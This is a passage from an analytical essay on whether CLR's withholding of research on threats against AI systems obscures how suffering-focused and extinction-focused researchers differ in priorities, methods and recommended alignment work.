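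Compassion gives threateners leverage, so a suffering-focused researcher may want defences against threats in place before developers make AI systems care strongly about human welfare. An extinction-focused researcher may see less reason to wait. If the detailed analysis of such threats is private, outsiders may know that the two researchers disagree but be unable to judge who has the better argument.

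Withholding therefore hides some differences much more than others. It has probably made the two fields' published topics look somewhat more alike, since CLR has held back work because of its subject and regards threats as a leading cause of s-risks. This effect is unlikely to be large, because CLR chose shared topics, has many of its people working on language models and has also been slow to publish ordinary work. Withholding hides even less about methods, which readers can see in the published game theory and experiments.

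Holding back threat research also does little to explain any confusion about priorities. CLR publicly states its main priority, and where suffering-focused writers have played down their moral views, the 2019 guidelines on pessimism are a more direct cause than caution about threats. The strongest case for a hidden difference concerns recommended actions. CLR's private analysis could have changed its view of which kinds of alignment work are safe, and readers of its published papers might never notice. This is plausible, but no public document shows that CLR has reached such a conclusion and kept it private.
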